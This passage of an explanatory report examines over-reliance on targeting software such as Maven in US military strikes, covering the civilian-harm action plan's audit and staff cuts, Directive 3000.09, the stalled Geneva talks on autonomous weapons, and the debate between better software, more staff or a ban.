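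Neither Central Command nor Palantir has published how many outdated records the new checks find or how many false warnings they give. Without those figures, staff can't know how far to trust the checks. For example, if ten records are out of date and staff find four by hand, six remain. If staff stop looking and the software finds seven, only three remain, but if it finds two, eight remain and the safeguard has made matters worse. The check that some staff had reportedly expected before the strike now exists, but some defence officials and outside experts still fear that old intelligence could cause another deadly error.

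### The American action plan and its audit

The broadest attempt to address the human causes of these errors was the Pentagon's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* of August 2022. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. One objective addressed misidentified targets and cognitive bias. Others covered knowledge of civilian life around targets, a shared database of incidents, investigations, and permanent staff for this work. The Pentagon also opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to advise commands and train their people.

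The DoD Inspector General reported in May 2026 that the Pentagon had made progress but had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives by the deadline. The Joint Staff disagreed about one objective, creating a steering committee, which it considered finished in 2024.

The programme had appeared to be doing better in February 2025. The evaluation's main text counts seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partially complete at that point, although an appendix lists six and five. Both counts may overstate progress, because an action could be rated mostly complete if more than half of the responsible organisations were on track to finish it, even if few had done so. Five of ten combatant commands had drafted their own policies, but few had practised assessing civilian harm.

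Some of the problems began well before the cuts. Fourteen organisations told the Inspector General that they had struggled to hire and train qualified people. The steering committee met seven times in two years and did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024, near the end of the plan. The incident database was supposedly on course for first use in October 2025, but user tests showed that it was unusable.

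In February 2025 the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or shrinking the centre, and the Army also wanted to scrap the action plan. The Secretary of Defense had still not announced a decision in April 2026, but organisations acted as though he had. The Army stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors, and one command said it had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025.

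*Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) cites figures from The Intercept showing that the centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and the team at Central Command from ten to one. Those who remain at the centre may not investigate the Minab strike. When Airwars tried to report civilian casualties to Southern Command, which runs the American strikes on boats, the command replied that it had no infrastructure for handling such reports.

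Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Inspector General that the department still complied with the law because the centre had full-time staff and a senior official was responsible for the policy. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The Inspector General replied that the law also assigns duties to the official and the centre, and that appointing people does not fulfil those duties.

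The audit can't show how many lives the programme saved, or would have saved. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures for evaluating the plan's effect, and the Pentagon refused. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the policies would almost certainly have reduced harm over the previous year. Joint Staff and command officials also told the Inspector General that the cuts raised the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. These are informed opinions, some from people with reason to defend the programme, and nobody has the measurements that could confirm them.

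### Can an institution over-rely on AI?

An institution over-relies on software if it removes people or procedures because it believes the software does their work, when the software doesn't do it well enough. Zhang's headline suggests that this has happened at the Pentagon. The cuts and the new Maven checks are both on record, but their timing doesn't fit that suggestion very well. Officials proposed the cuts in early 2025, a year before the Minab strike, and the Maven office added the checks after the strike. Allam attributes the cuts to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality", not to confidence in AI.

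More accurately, the Pentagon first removed a human safeguard for other reasons and later filled part of the gap with software. This would become over-reliance if officials now left the posts empty on the grounds that Maven checks the targets. It would be good evidence of this if officials gave that reason in budget papers or staffing decisions.

The software could replace only some of the work. It may detect that a building labelled as a barracks has a playground, but it doesn't train a command's staff, interview survivors, or make another agency correct its database. It also can't easily reveal its own omissions, and investigating past harm was one of the few ways the Pentagon could have discovered them. An institution that cuts its investigators will learn of fewer errors, which may make its software look better than it is.

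### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the first edition listed failures in human-machine interaction among the causes of unintended attacks. The current edition, from January 2023, requires rigorous verification of hardware and software. It also requires that the weapons be designed to let their users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

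Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive never explains what level of human judgement is appropriate or who decides. This matters for over-reliance because an operator with ten seconds to approve a target still exercises some judgement, and the directive gives no standard for deciding whether it is enough. Michael Horowitz, then the responsible Pentagon official and a co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon but sets requirements. Those requirements can keep a bad weapon out of service, but they do much less when operators stop checking a good one.

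The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which appears to leave out much of the software that recommends targets to people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes covering any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would close a gap as armies automate more of the process, but it would not obviously cover Maven as officials describe it, because a person still decides on each strike. Over-reliance is a problem when a person makes the decision, so a rule aimed at it would also have to cover software that informs that decision.

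On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. Writing in July, while the update was pending, Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because policy requires an operator's approval. These weapons could attack without it, so if the crew approves every target automatically, the weapon is effectively autonomous.

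The 90 days ended on 3 September. That week, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* still urged the Pentagon to build human control into the weapons instead of concentrating on definitions. This would force a person to take part in each attack, but it couldn't ensure that the person looks carefully. Congress may add its own requirements, since a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

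### The UN talks in Geneva

States have made less progress on international rules. They have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a new protocol.

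Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that a clear majority supported negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a report in The Guardian, names seven states that led this push, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico.

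The text grew weaker during the last night. According to Løvold, a "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the draft still included negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia objected, and by 3:30 a.m. the references to negotiating and to prohibitions were gone. On 21 November the parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

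The accounts agree that the talks failed to produce a specific mandate for binding rules, as Ziegler (2026) also reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, but they differ on who was responsible. The Guardian's report stresses Russian objections, while Løvold, who favours a treaty, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blame the United States as well.

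No new international duty to counter automation bias is therefore expected soon. An instrument could require states to train crews with realistic failures, or to tell them how often a system is wrong. But the parties did not agree on what it would contain or whether it would be legally binding, so it may still include language on automation bias that places no obligation on states. Its scope is also uncertain. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots considers AI in the targeting cycle part of the problem, but a text limited to weapons that attack by themselves would exclude the software behind many of the known cases.

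### Better software, more staff or a ban

People who want to protect civilians disagree about where to start. Larry Lewis and Ronald Arkin put much of their hope in better technology. Software could prevent some of the mistakes that Lewis found in past strikes. It can warn a crew that they are tracking the wrong vehicle or watch the edges of an image while the operator looks at the centre, and it doesn't get tired. Arkin adds that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself. If machines can prevent mistakes that people have made for decades, refusing to use them also leads to deaths.

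Results from the field don't yet support this. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation of early military AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, adds that there is no evidence of more accurate targeting either. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase in deaths, since the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may have changed at the same time. It is also weak evidence about newer software. But supporters still need to show a benefit outside a test range. Armies have also mostly used such systems to find more targets faster, which is not the use Lewis and Arkin have in mind.

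Others argue that people and procedures matter more than the software. A working procedure for passing on the analyst's correction would have protected the school in Minab without any AI, and an adequate civilian-harm team might have noticed that the procedure was missing. On this view, replacing an old targeting system matters less than making somebody responsible for each record and giving them the authority to delay a strike.

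This position better explains how most of the documented errors arose, but armies with far more staff made similar errors. American forces attacked the hospital in Kunduz although it was on the no-strike list, and the Pentagon never measured whether its later reforms worked. Extra reviewers also add little if they all read the same record, because they are likely to repeat any errors in it. And no army could afford enough people to examine every building in a country, so even a well-staffed centre would need software to decide where to look.

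Human Rights Watch and the ICRC want binding limits, including prohibitions on some autonomous weapons. The danger that human checks will erode is a good reason for such limits. Crews trust a machine more as it appears to succeed, commanders reward speed, and civilians are the ones harmed when a check is missed. Every remedy that relies on vigilance has to work against these pressures for years. A ban on letting software choose people as targets, for example, doesn't depend on whether a crew is still alert in the eighth month of a war. Armies also find it hard to give up a weapon once they have built their plans around it, so the limits should be set early.

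Leaving safeguards against fully autonomous weapons to companies is unreliable, because if one supplier refuses to remove them, another might agree. According to the Arms Control Association, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed these safeguards from the use of its models, and the Pentagon responded with coercive measures.

A ban on autonomous weapons would miss many of the cases that worry its supporters. People approved the targets that Lavender proposed, and officials say people decided on the strikes in Iran. A broad ban might also rule out useful devices, such as a missile that turns away when it detects a red cross. To address over-reliance, a ban would also have to cover how people use recommendations. For instance, it could forbid an attack on a building unless someone has confirmed the building's current use from a source other than the one that proposed it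 as a target. Investigators could check compliance afterwards if armies recorded which sources their staff had opened.
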